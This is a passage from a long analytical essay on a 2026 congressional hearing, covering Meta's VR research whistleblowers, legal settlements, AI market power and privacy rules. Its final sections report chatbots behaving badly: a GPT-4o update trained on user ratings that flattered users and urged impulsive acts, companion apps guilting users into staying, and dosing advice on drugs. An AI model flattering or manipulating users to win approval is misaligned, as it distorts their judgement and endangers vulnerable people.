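Meta replied that privacy law requires it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. The law does require this, which could explain why Meta deleted the recording. It explains the omission from the report less well, because the researchers could have described the incident without identifying the family. Two people who were in the room agree on what happened, which is strong evidence, but if they are right, Meta destroyed the best evidence for their account.

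Sattizahn claimed more broadly that lawyers had shaped and limited research on children. According to the Post, the limits tightened after 2021, when another former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers. Meta's lawyers suggested that researchers do their most sensitive work under attorney-client privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. In their letter to Grassley, the whistleblowers' lawyers quoted a 2023 message in which a Meta lawyer told a researcher to avoid collecting data that showed children using the headsets "due to regulatory concerns".

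That advice makes sense as a legal strategy. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. For a service aimed at the general public, this duty mostly begins when the company actually knows that a particular user is a child. A researcher who records children's ages may give the company that knowledge and create a legal problem for it. Savage told the senators that she couldn't say what percentage of children in VR came to harm, because Meta hadn't allowed her to do the research.

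A Meta spokesperson called the claims at the hearing nonsense and said they relied on documents picked to create a false narrative. The company said it had never banned research with young people and had approved nearly 180 VR-related studies since the start of 2022, on subjects including youth safety and well-being.

The 180 studies are good evidence that there was no total ban, but their number can't settle Sattizahn's complaint, which was about which questions the lawyers let researchers ask and which answers they let them keep. Meta has a fair point that the whistleblowers chose the documents, so outsiders can't tell how typical they are. But Meta has the rest of the files and could answer the charge by publishing the studies.

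A ruling in a separate case in October 2025 gave some support to Sattizahn's account of the lawyers. A judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta couldn't use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain communications, because there was reason to believe its lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings to limit the company's liability. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling was a preliminary decision about evidence and concerned research on teenagers and social media, but it suggests that the behaviour Sattizahn described was not confined to the VR teams.

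### The New Mexico trial and the dismissals

Sattizahn testified at the trial in the New Mexico attorney general's lawsuit against Meta over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. According to the whistleblowers' lawyers, Meta's lawyers used part of their cross-examination to ask him to confirm who "Charlie" and "Delta" were. Meta had also tried to get him to answer in November 2025, when a court upheld his objection. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had endangered children and misled the public about its platforms' safety, and it awarded New Mexico $375 million. The verdict supports Sattizahn only indirectly. The jurors heard Meta challenge him and still sided with the state, but they didn't have to decide whether he was right about VR.

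By then DeFriez had lost his job, and Sevedge lost his in May. Their lawyers call both dismissals retaliation. They write that each man had excellent performance reviews and was the only person on his team to be dismissed. DeFriez had shared the Post's article on an internal message board, where the human resources department quickly deleted it. His manager then told him that the department had been monitoring him for seven months. The lawyers also argue that Meta could have identified both men from its logs of who opened which files, and from hidden codes that mark each employee's copy of a document.

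Meta blamed a reorganisation, and the timing makes this more plausible than the lawyers' letter suggests. The company cut more than a thousand jobs in its VR division in January, when DeFriez got his notice, and thousands more across the company in May. But Meta could also have used the layoffs to get rid of a troublesome employee, so the timing doesn't clear it. Grassley asked the company to respond by 5 August, and complained that it still hadn't fully answered his April 2025 letter about another whistleblower.

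Almost everything the public knows about Meta's VR research came from employees who copied documents at some risk to their careers. If the two men's dismissals convince other employees that Meta will find and fire them, they may not disclose what they know.

### The $16.68 billion settlement

In August 2026 a group of states led by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial. They alleged that the company had broken consumer protection and children's data laws, lied about the risks of its platforms, and designed Facebook and Instagram to hook young users with features such as infinite scrolling. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that Béjar, another former employee, blamed a culture created by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and said it was "practically impossible" to release well-being and safety features.

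AFP's *Some of Meta's safety tools were 'designed to fail'* (2026) reported that Meta faced up to $200 billion in penalties and the risk that the court would force fundamental changes to its business. About a week after Béjar testified, Meta settled with a bipartisan coalition of 51 attorneys general for up to $16.68 billion, roughly one month of its 2025 revenue.

Meta was also promoting new safety features for teenagers. On 27 August, three weeks before Jayapal's hearing, Martínez interviewed Sattizahn for NPR about the settlement and how well the features would work (*Former Meta employee on company's settlement*, 2026). Sattizahn was therefore a topical witness as well as an experienced one.

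In a statement the same day, Jayapal and her fellow co-chairs of the Monopoly Busters Caucus said the settlement "confirms the danger Big Tech surveillance poses to our kids and families", according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal. They accused Meta of watching children's every move, knowing that its products were driving some of them to suicide, and hiding the proof. They also accused Meta and its peers of rushing surveillance AI to market with the "exact same disregard" for children's safety and for human life. This is the clearest written link between Sattizahn's evidence and the subject of the September hearing.

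The settlement confirms less than the co-chairs claim. They don't cite any admission of fault by Meta, and companies that settle cases like this usually deny wrongdoing. American courts generally won't accept a settlement as proof of the claims it resolves, because a defendant can have good reasons to pay even if it expects to win. With $200 billion at stake, a company that cared only about its average losses would pay $16.68 billion to avoid a one-in-twelve chance of the full penalty. The attorneys general also gave up the chance of a much larger award, presumably because they might have lost.

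It is still reasonable to infer that Meta took the risk of losing seriously, and the sworn testimony from the trial remains evidence. The New Mexico verdict involved far less money, but it is stronger support for the claim that Meta misled the public, because a jury decided that question.

Even a complete victory for the states would have confirmed only part of the co-chairs' argument about surveillance. The allegations about children's data fit that argument well, but a company could use infinite scrolling or lie without tracking anyone, although Meta's advertising business does give it a reason to keep people scrolling. The co-chairs also called for breaking up monopolies, which the states' case wasn't about. A federal judge had ruled nine months earlier that Meta was not a monopolist, a decision the Monopoly Busters Caucus chairs called "dead wrong and dangerous".

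### Can outsiders judge a product without the company's research?

If a company publishes reassuring studies and hides alarming ones, its published research is a poor guide to safety. Outsiders can partly correct for this by treating silence as a bad sign, but only if they know a study exists. If the company avoids doing the study at all, as Savage alleged, they can infer very little from its silence.

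In January 2027, Democrats will gain the subpoena power that Jayapal lacked in September. A committee can then demand studies that Meta buried, but not studies that Meta's lawyers talked a researcher out of starting. Hendrix and Jackson are tracking the technology investigations that lawmakers have promised, with separate categories for AI companies and for platforms and privacy.

Outsiders can do some safety research without Meta's permission or data. Béjar and academic researchers did this when they tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. In their report, published in September 2025, they judged that 30 of the features were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta called the report misleading.

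Chatbots are even easier to test this way, because anyone can type in a question and save the answer, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did with ChatGPT. Users also have a written record of their conversations. Turner-Scott learned what ChatGPT had told her son by opening his computer, while the German mother learned what had happened in VR only because her son spoke up. So Sattizahn's argument is somewhat weaker for chatbots than for headsets.

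But only OpenAI can count how many users ask about mixing drugs, how many get a dose in reply, and whether the number rose after it released GPT-4o. In October 2025 it published an estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to more than a million people. Nobody outside the company could easily check the estimate.

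### Meta's own chatbots

Sattizahn's evidence applies most readily to other Meta products, because they share the same senior executives and legal department. But there is direct evidence about Meta's chatbots, which is a better guide to them than his.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, of rules for what its chatbots could write. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Staff from Meta's legal, public policy and engineering teams had approved them. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages errors that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers, and in January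 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

The document supports the co-chairs' charge of carelessness better than anything from the VR research does. Several departments are unlikely to have approved such a rule by accident. As with the VR research, parents learned about the rule only because someone leaked it. But the document is evidence of a bad policy rather than of suppressed research, and Meta changed the policy within days of its exposure.

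Meta has studied its rivals' chatbots as well. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on a WIRED investigation, reports that hundreds of contractors on one Meta project posed as teenagers to test how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the companion service Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex. A company might run such tests responsibly, to improve its own safeguards, or less responsibly, to find out how little its competitors were doing. In either case, Meta collected evidence about the risks chatbots pose to children that would have been useful to parents, and the public learned of the project from journalists.

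### OpenAI

Sattizahn never worked at OpenAI, and nothing he disclosed concerns its products. But campaigners were already covering Meta and AI chatbots together in September 2025. The Tech Oversight Project's newsletter *Ted Cruz AI Moratorium Reboot, Whistleblowers Testify About Meta Cover-Up* led with three new lawsuits over Character.AI's chatbots and announced coverage of the Meta testimony in the same issue.

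The best reason to apply his evidence to OpenAI is that the two companies have similar incentives. In a product liability case, an internal study that found a danger can help a family prove the company knew about it and failed to warn them. OpenAI's lawyers have the same motive as Meta's to discourage such studies. OpenAI has also restricted what former employees could disclose. Until May 2024, it threatened in its exit agreements to take away the vested equity of people who criticised the company. It dropped the threat after journalists reported it, and Altman apologised.

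A motive isn't proof, though, and OpenAI has published some unflattering research. In March 2025, it and the MIT Media Lab released a four-week trial of nearly 1,000 people in which the heaviest ChatGPT users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. OpenAI also published the health test on which GPT-4o did poorly. COPPA raises the awkward question of which users are children. Meta's lawyer had advised a researcher not to look into it, but OpenAI began using software in January 2026 to estimate which ChatGPT users were under 18.

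However, WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two economic researchers had left partly for that reason. This is closer to Sattizahn's complaint than anything else known about OpenAI, but it concerns jobs and the economy, not the safety of people using ChatGPT.

Sam Nelson's case also differs from the ones Sattizahn described because Sam was already an adult when he first asked ChatGPT about drugs. The laws on children's data that gave Meta a reason not to count its youngest users therefore didn't apply to him. Internal OpenAI documents like Meta's would help his parents most, by showing whether staff knew before or after the launch of GPT-4o that it gave people dosing advice, and what they did about it. The parents' lawyers can request those records in the lawsuit, and a judge can enforce the request.

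## What is Amba Kak's case that AI rests on surveillance and market power?

As with Sattizahn, there is no good written account of what Amba Kak told the September hearing. Her argument is easier to follow in her two earlier appearances before official committees, in July 2024 and May 2025. The first was about privacy law and the second about a proposed ban on state AI laws, so neither shows what she emphasised in September.

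Kak is co-executive director of AI Now and a former adviser on AI to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust and consumer protection law. In 2024 testimony, she warned the Senate Commerce Committee of a "seamless transition of big tech from surveillance monopolies to AI monopolies". She meant that companies such as Google and Meta, which grew rich by collecting data about people, would use that data and the same practices to dominate AI.

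Ten months later Kak was blunter about the market. She said that when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, new challengers seemed likely to disrupt the industry, but by 2025 she saw only the established giants and a few other companies that couldn't survive without them, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). In 2024 she had talked mostly about personal data, but her opening statement in 2025 based its argument about market power on the "enormous resources" needed to build AI.

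### How the advantages reinforce each other

Kak describes a loop. A company that already has data, computing power and customers can build AI more easily than a newcomer. It then adds the AI to products people already use, and their use brings in more data and money.

In their written statement to the Senate, Kak and her colleague Sarah Myers West argued that data gives some companies an edge because "quality data is scarce". They were referring to text that people have checked and rated, specialised records from fields such as finance and health care, and large collections that come with assurances of accuracy. Google can use data from YouTube, and potentially Gmail and Google Drive, while smaller developers have to get their data from someone else. In early 2024, Reddit agreed to license its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year. Kak told the senators that Reddit had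 sold the posts to "the highest bidder", but the deal was less exclusive than that suggests, because Reddit had also signed an agreement with OpenAI two months before she spoke.

Training also takes a lot of computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent it out through their cloud services, and Synergy Research Group estimated in mid-2025 that the three had about 63% of the world market. Building an alternative is expensive. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in February 2026 that it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year, mostly on data centres and their equipment.

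A start-up without that kind of money can get cash and computing power from a cloud company. In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of three such partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, which involved more than $20 billion of investment. The cloud companies received rights to some of the start-ups' revenue or equity, and the right to be consulted about some of their decisions. The start-ups also had to spend much of the money on their backers' cloud services, which returned it to the investors as sales.

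Kak told the House subcommittee that Big Tech can "play kingmaker" by deciding who gets computing power and access to customers. FTC staff had similar worries, writing that the partnerships could make it harder for a start-up to change suppliers, leave less computing power for other developers, and give the cloud companies confidential information about a competitor's technology. They presented these as possible effects and did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law. Britain's competition authority examined all three under its merger rules and decided that none qualified for a full investigation.

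Later deals loosened some of these ties but involved much larger sums. In October 2025 OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which held about 27% of the company. In exchange for new terms, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing needs, and within a week OpenAI had signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In November Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which already had money from Amazon and Google. A start-up with several rich suppliers competing for its business doesn't have to accept any one supplier's terms, but, as Kak said, it still depends on them as a group.

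The next advantage is distribution. Google put AI-written summaries above its search results, and by July 2025 more than 2 billion people were seeing them each month. Meta added an assistant to WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Neither company had to persuade people to install anything. Google also paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones, and in 2025 it began paying Samsung to preinstall its Gemini chatbot.

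In December 2025, Meta started using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which posts and advertisements to show them. Most users couldn't opt out.

The best evidence that this kind of loop can protect a dominant company comes from search. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that it used what people searched for and clicked on to improve its results. It is less clear that chatbots benefit in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, and said that extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was partly to blame.

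AI Now has since put more emphasis on money. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Testifies Before the House Committee* (2025) summarises Kak's May 2025 appearance as covering how Big Tech "rigged the AI market". Two weeks later AI Now published a report, *Artificial Power*, with a chapter called "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose". The chapter title refers to the largest companies' ability to make money from selling computing power even if the AI products that run on it never turn a profit. In June 2026 West told the Senate Banking Committee that the industry endangers the US economy "whether or not there is an AI bubble", according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

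### Three practices called surveillance

In discussions of AI, "surveillance" can mean gathering data to train models, profiling customers to sell to them, or monitoring by employers and governments. Each can happen without the others, and Kak's argument about monopoly fits some of them much better than others.

Kak's main examples of how companies gather training data were Meta and Google, which had changed their terms so that they could train AI on what users had posted. Meta notified its European users, as the law there required, but not its American ones. She also pointed out that chatbots sometimes leak personal details from their training data. These are real privacy problems, but a company training a language model mostly wants to learn how people write, and has little interest in any particular person. "Surveillance" fits better when the data was already private. In 2023, for instance,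 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had indefinitely kept recordings of children's voices from its Alexa speakers. The company had said it needed them to improve the product.

Profiling is closer to the ordinary meaning of surveillance, because the company wants to know about the individual. In July 2024 Kak predicted that the high cost of AI would push AI companies towards profiling. She noted that language models could infer personal details from general prompts, and said that "all roads might well be leading us right back" to surveillance advertising. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, chosen partly by the subject of the conversation. It promised not to sell users' conversations to advertisers, not to let advertisers influence the answers, and to keep advertisements away from discussions of health.

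Kak was right about OpenAI, but "all roads" was too strong. Anthropic, which makes most of its money from businesses, announced the same month that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of advertisements. Kak had also said that AI had no viable business model. Many people and companies now pay for it directly, but they may not pay enough. Two days before Jayapal's press release, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the real reason for talk of a slowdown might be how fast OpenAI and Anthropic were spending investors' money. A company spending that fast will find advertising hard to resist.

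Monitoring by employers and the state has the weakest connection to Big Tech's power. In May 2025, Kak told the House about an automated system that cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and another that falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. Academic researchers designed the Arkansas method, and smaller contractors built Michigan's system, so neither case supports her claim in the same speech that "the very same players" lead the AI market.

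Government surveillance also raises different legal questions, because the Constitution limits the state but mostly doesn't apply to private companies. Civil liberties groups made this case to Congress separately in June 2026. *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans' Rights from Government AI* (Richman, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for safeguards before agencies adopt AI. Six days later, the American Civil Liberties Union testified about government surveillance programmes at another shadow hearing, held by Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee (Hamadanchy, 2026, *Statement of Kia Hamadanchy*).

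Federal agencies have avoided asking judges for warrants by buying location data from commercial brokers, including data that phone apps collected for advertising. A limit on commercial collection would leave the agencies with less data to buy.

### Surveillance pricing at Uber and Lyft

The Monopoly Busters Caucus took up profiling in a June 2026 letter to Uber and Lyft. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, had compared what the two companies charged different customers for the same route at roughly the same time. According to the Office of Rep. Chris Deluzio, which gave a Minneapolis route as an example, Consumer Reports found that the companies routinely charged significantly different prices. The caucus's co-chairs called this AI-driven surveillance pricing.

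A price difference alone doesn't show that a company used personal data. Fares on these apps can change within seconds as drivers accept other trips, so two requests made at "roughly the same time" may get different prices. The company might also be offering some customers a discount, or testing prices at random. To rule these out, a researcher would need to request many rides at the same moment from accounts that differ in only one respect, such as how often their owners had accepted high fares.

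In an earlier study, in September 2025, Consumer Reports and two campaign groups had more than 400 volunteers add the same groceries to their baskets on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was sometimes 23% above the lowest. Instacart replied that it had assigned the prices at random and hadn't used personal data. The study couldn't disprove that, though Instacart stopped the tests within two weeks of the study's publication.

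Uber has made a similar denial. In November 2025, after New York began requiring companies to tell customers when an algorithm had used their personal data to set a price, an Uber spokesperson said its fares depended only on geography and demand. Ryan Calo, a law professor who testified alongside Kak in July 2024, told the senators that Uber had once looked at whether people would pay more when their phone batteries were low. Uber's head of economic research had said publicly in 2016 that they would, but that Uber didn't use the information to set fares.

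The evidence that companies could price this way is stronger than the evidence that they commonly do. In January 2025, FTC staff reported on firms that sell pricing tools to retailers. The tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements, and the firms had at least 250 clients. But the staff relied on hypothetical examples and did not measure how many shoppers had paid more as a result.

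Surveillance pricing also shows most clearly how Kak's two themes, surveillance and market power, depend on each other. In a crowded market, a seller that knows a customer is desperate still can't charge much extra, because the customer can go elsewhere. Most American cities have only two large ride apps, so knowing who is desperate is worth more. Passengers can compare the two, but that doesn't help if both companies have concluded that they're desperate.

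Some customers gain from personal prices. When the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested them on the business customers of the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, they estimated that more than 60% would pay less than under a single profit-maximising price. But customers as a group would lose out, because the rest would pay enough extra to outweigh those savings.

Republicans were also interested. At the Senate subcommittee hearing on 4 August, the chair, Josh Hawley of Missouri, said that boosters promised AI would transform the economy for the better and asked "whose betterment will this transformation lead to?", according to his office's *Hawley Exposes Predatory AI Surveillance Pricing, Consumer Data Harvesting in Subcommittee Hearing* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's witness list included a lawyer from an antimonopoly group and a policy counsel from the main grocery workers'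 union. Lindsay Owens, whose organisation had helped run the Instacart study, told the committee that the subject came down to an old principle, that "Americans deserve fair pricing".

### Is Big Tech really dominant?

The FTC tried to prove in court that Meta had a monopoly and lost when Judge James Boasberg decided the case on 18 November 2025. That loss is the biggest problem for anyone who calls Meta a monopoly. The FTC had argued that Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Under that definition, Meta's main competitor was Snapchat.

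Boasberg thought the definition was out of date. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest watching videos from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offer. When Meta's apps stopped working for several hours in 2021, people switched to TikTok and YouTube, and when TikTok was briefly unavailable in the US in January 2025, people switched to Meta's apps. Once he counted TikTok as a competitor, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly.

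In their statement on the ruling, the Monopoly Busters Caucus's chairs replied that Meta had "bought or buried every serious rival", and that real competition means the freedom to delete an app "without getting shut out of the conversation". The second point describes well why people stay on WhatsApp, but it is less convincing for Facebook and Instagram if people mostly use them to watch strangers' videos. The chairs' complaint about the acquisitions is stronger, because Boasberg required the FTC to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, and so didn't decide whether it had one when it bought Instagram in 2012. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

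The ruling covered social networks, not AI, but it suggests a weakness in Kak's argument. Meta had more data about Americans' social lives than any other company, yet TikTok took a large part of their attention. Google has fared much worse in court. Besides Mehta's decision on search, another judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the market for online advertising technology. The label "surveillance monopoly" is therefore fair for Google but contested for Meta.

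OpenAI and Anthropic are a bigger problem for Kak's argument. Neither began with a search engine, a phone or a social network, yet both make stronger models than Meta, Amazon or Microsoft has built. Most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users sought it out. Mehta cited the new competitors as a reason not to make Google sell its Chrome browser, writing in September 2025 that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades.

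Kak replies that these AI developers depend on Big Tech for money and computers. Their cloud contracts support this, but dependence doesn't always make them weak. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic and would lose a great deal by cutting it off. The developers also have some power over which other companies succeed. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the access that Windsurf, a maker of coding software, had to its models, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. The AI market may end up with a few powerful companies at each level, including some that Kak doesn't have in mind. Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips, has become enormously profitable without a large business in personal data.

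Cheap models are another source of competition. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry in January 2025 by releasing a strong reasoning model with open weights, which anyone could download and run. Other Chinese developers have followed, and the best open models now trail the best closed ones by only months. At the July 2024 hearing, Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued that openness helps stop power from concentrating in a few companies. It certainly makes it harder for a model's maker to overcharge. But open weights weaken OpenAI's position more than Microsoft's, because someone still has to run the models. Microsoft was offering DeepSeek's model on its own cloud within ten days.

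It is still unclear whether personal data gives companies much of an advantage in building AI. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, mainly on text from public web pages and books. Meta has billions of people's posts but has trailed companies that have none. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose workers write and label training data, which suggests that the data Meta already had wasn't what it needed.

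In 2024, Kak and West expected public data to dwindle or lose value as websites restricted access and publishers demanded payment, leaving companies with private data further ahead. They were right that public data would become harder to get. That July, researchers at the Data Provenance Initiative found that more than a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sources in one widely used collection had become off limits, mostly within a year. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

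But any rich company can pay these costs. Companies get the scarce data that Kak and West described, such as expert writing and human ratings, mostly by paying people rather than watching them. Their case for market power is therefore much stronger on computing and distribution than on personal data. Surveillance matters more once a company offers an AI product to a billion people and needs to make money from it.

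### Data minimisation

Kak's main proposal in July 2024 was a federal privacy law built around data minimisation, a rule that a company may collect and keep only the data it needs to provide the service requested. "Data privacy regulation is AI regulation," she told the senators. She preferred this rule to relying on users' consent because people can't realistically judge what a company might do with their data years later, and because the limits would apply regardless of what users had agreed to.

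A limit on data collection would require a company to justify gathering the data. Kak's example was Recall, a Microsoft feature that takes frequent screenshots of a user's screen. A security researcher had quickly shown how malware could extract these images. Kak thought Microsoft might never have announced Recall if it had first had to assess the risk. After the criticism, Microsoft delayed Recall and released it in April 2025 with stronger security and only for users who turned it on, so public pressure achieved part of what she wanted.

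A purpose limit would stop a company that collected data for one reason from using it for another. Google could use a person's emails to run Gmail, for example, but not to train an unrelated model. Kak argued that this would protect both competition and privacy by preventing the largest companies from pooling data across their services. She also wanted to ban some uses, including targeted advertising to children and software marketed as able to detect emotions.

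Congress had been close to passing something like this. Kak praised a bipartisan draft from April 2024, but a House committee cancelled its vote on the bill two weeks before she testified. Maryland went ahead with its own privacy law, which since April 2026 has limited companies to collecting what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for a product or service the customer has asked for. Jayapal's charter plan goes further than either and would ban AI companies' "predatory commercial surveillance" altogether, according to her office.

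The effect of a minimisation rule would depend on who decides what data a service needs. A ride app needs a passenger's location but not the phone's battery level, so the rule would work well against the kind of pricing Calo described. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot, because OpenAI could argue that a personal assistant needs to remember almost everything its user has written. Kak and West conceded that countries with privacy laws had seen "major gaps and ambiguities in implementation".

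Privacy rules can also help the companies that Kak wants to restrain. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the European Union's main privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Google lost less business than its smaller competitors. At the May 2025 hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that costly and contradictory state AI laws would end up "decimating little tech innovators".

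Kak and West were aware of this danger. They wrote that governments too often keep privacy and competition law apart, and pointed to a European rule that stops only the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent. Limiting the rule to those platforms avoids most of Thierer's objection. But they would still have the models they trained on data from before the rule, unless regulators also made them delete those models. The FTC has occasionally done that to smaller companies. In 2021, for example, it made the photo app Everalbum destroy facial recognition software trained on users' pictures without proper consent.

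## Do surveillance and monopoly explain chatbot harms?

To get from monopoly to a death like Sam Nelson's, Jayapal's argument needs roughly five steps:

1. AI companies profit from people's attention and personal data.
2. This leads them to build chatbots that keep people talking and confiding.
3. Chatbots built that way are more likely to give dangerous answers.
4. Weak competition lets the companies ignore the harm.
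5. So the remedy must change the market as well as the product.

The written record of the hearing supports only steps 1 and 4, and only thinly. The press release that Targeted News Service carried mentions surveillance AI and monopolists, but its opening doesn't explain why either would lead a chatbot to give a teenager drug advice. Step 5 comes from Jayapal's charter announcement two weeks later, in which she promised to fix the root of the problem by "disrupting the way the AI market is structured", according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal.

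In the written accounts of the hearing, no one states steps 2 and 3, but the argument fails without them because a company could collect all the data it liked and still sell a safe chatbot. The Monopoly Busters Caucus's November 2025 statement on the Meta ruling has a similar gap, since it doesn't explain how surveillance advertising would damage teenagers' mental health.

### How chatbot companies make money

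Advertising funded the social networks that Jayapal criticises, but has funded much less of the chatbot industry. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025. Around 70% of its revenue that autumn came from people paying for ChatGPT, typically $20 a month, although only about one user in twenty paid. It earned most of the rest from businesses and software developers, who are also Anthropic's main customers. Google sells subscriptions to its Gemini chatbot and shows advertisements with its AI search results. Meta gives its assistant away and earns nearly all its money from advertising.

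A flat subscription gives a company little reason to prolong a conversation, because the company pays for the computing power each reply uses. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it more than he had expected. But OpenAI wants people to renew, and someone who confides in ChatGPT every day is less likely to cancel.

Free users cost OpenAI money and brought in almost none until 2026, but they still made the company more attractive to investors. Investors will pay a lot for a stake in a company with a fast-growing audience because they expect it to earn money from that audience eventually. About a third of American adults had used ChatGPT by June 2025, roughly double the share in 2023, according to a Pew survey that the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (2025) cited in a memo on chatbots.

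OpenAI began testing advertisements on its free and $8-a-month plans in February 2026. A chatbot funded by advertising earns more from longer conversations because they have room for more advertisements. The first step of the argument therefore describes OpenAI better now than it did when Sam was using ChatGPT, because he died eight months before the test began.

The claim about personal data was already accurate in 2025. OpenAI trains its models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, but excludes business customers' conversations by default. Anthropic adopted a similar default for consumers that autumn, and keeps their conversations for up to five years unless they opt out. Stanford researchers led by Jennifer King reviewed the privacy policies of six leading American developers in 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Because chats can be used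 for training, a company can want this data even if it has no advertising business.

Companies also use conversations to personalise their chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory so that it could draw on all of a user's past chats. This makes ChatGPT more useful but also harder to leave, since a rival chatbot would start without that history. Memory is the ChatGPT feature that best fits the hearing's account of data and market power working together. However, ChatGPT users deliberately type in most of the information, unlike people tracked across the web by advertising networks.

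### Do companies build chatbots to keep people talking?

Surveillance and monopoly clearly explain some chatbot harms. In 2025 researchers at Harvard Business School studied 1,200 conversations in which users of six popular companion apps said goodbye. In about four in ten, the chatbot's reply pressed the user to stay, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with about 3,300 adults, replies like these led to up to 14 times as many messages after the goodbye. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. One of the six apps, run as a well-being service, used none of these tactics, which shows that the technology doesn't require them.

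For ChatGPT, which isn't a companion app, the best evidence comes from the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more common. The signals include accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

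According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

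Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and the company chose to release it. The New York Times reported that November that users in this trial were also more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. If so, OpenAI had a commercial reason to favour this version despite the testers' doubts.

This episode supports a narrower claim than step 2. The model became sycophantic because OpenAI trained it partly to win users' approval. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the company was trying to prolong conversations or draw out secrets. Tracking people for advertising played no part, so a company that had never sold ads could have made the same mistake.

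OpenAI's later behaviour is mixed evidence. In August 2025 it wrote that it didn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, and it began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. That month it also replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5. Some users were so upset at losing the old model that OpenAI gave it back to paying customers within days. In October, according to the Times, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

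Some users dislike flattery, which complicates the idea that sycophancy is good for business. Many of the ChatGPT users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found it irritating, and one wrote about wanting to scream at the chatbot to just answer the question. Only about 0.26% worried that it gave people an inflated view of themselves. But people who write about flattery have already noticed it. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. People probably dislike obvious praise but enjoy agreement when they mistake it for good judgment. A company that trains on ratings would then learn to remove the compliments but keep the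 agreement, which is more dangerous.

### Does pleasing the user make answers more dangerous?

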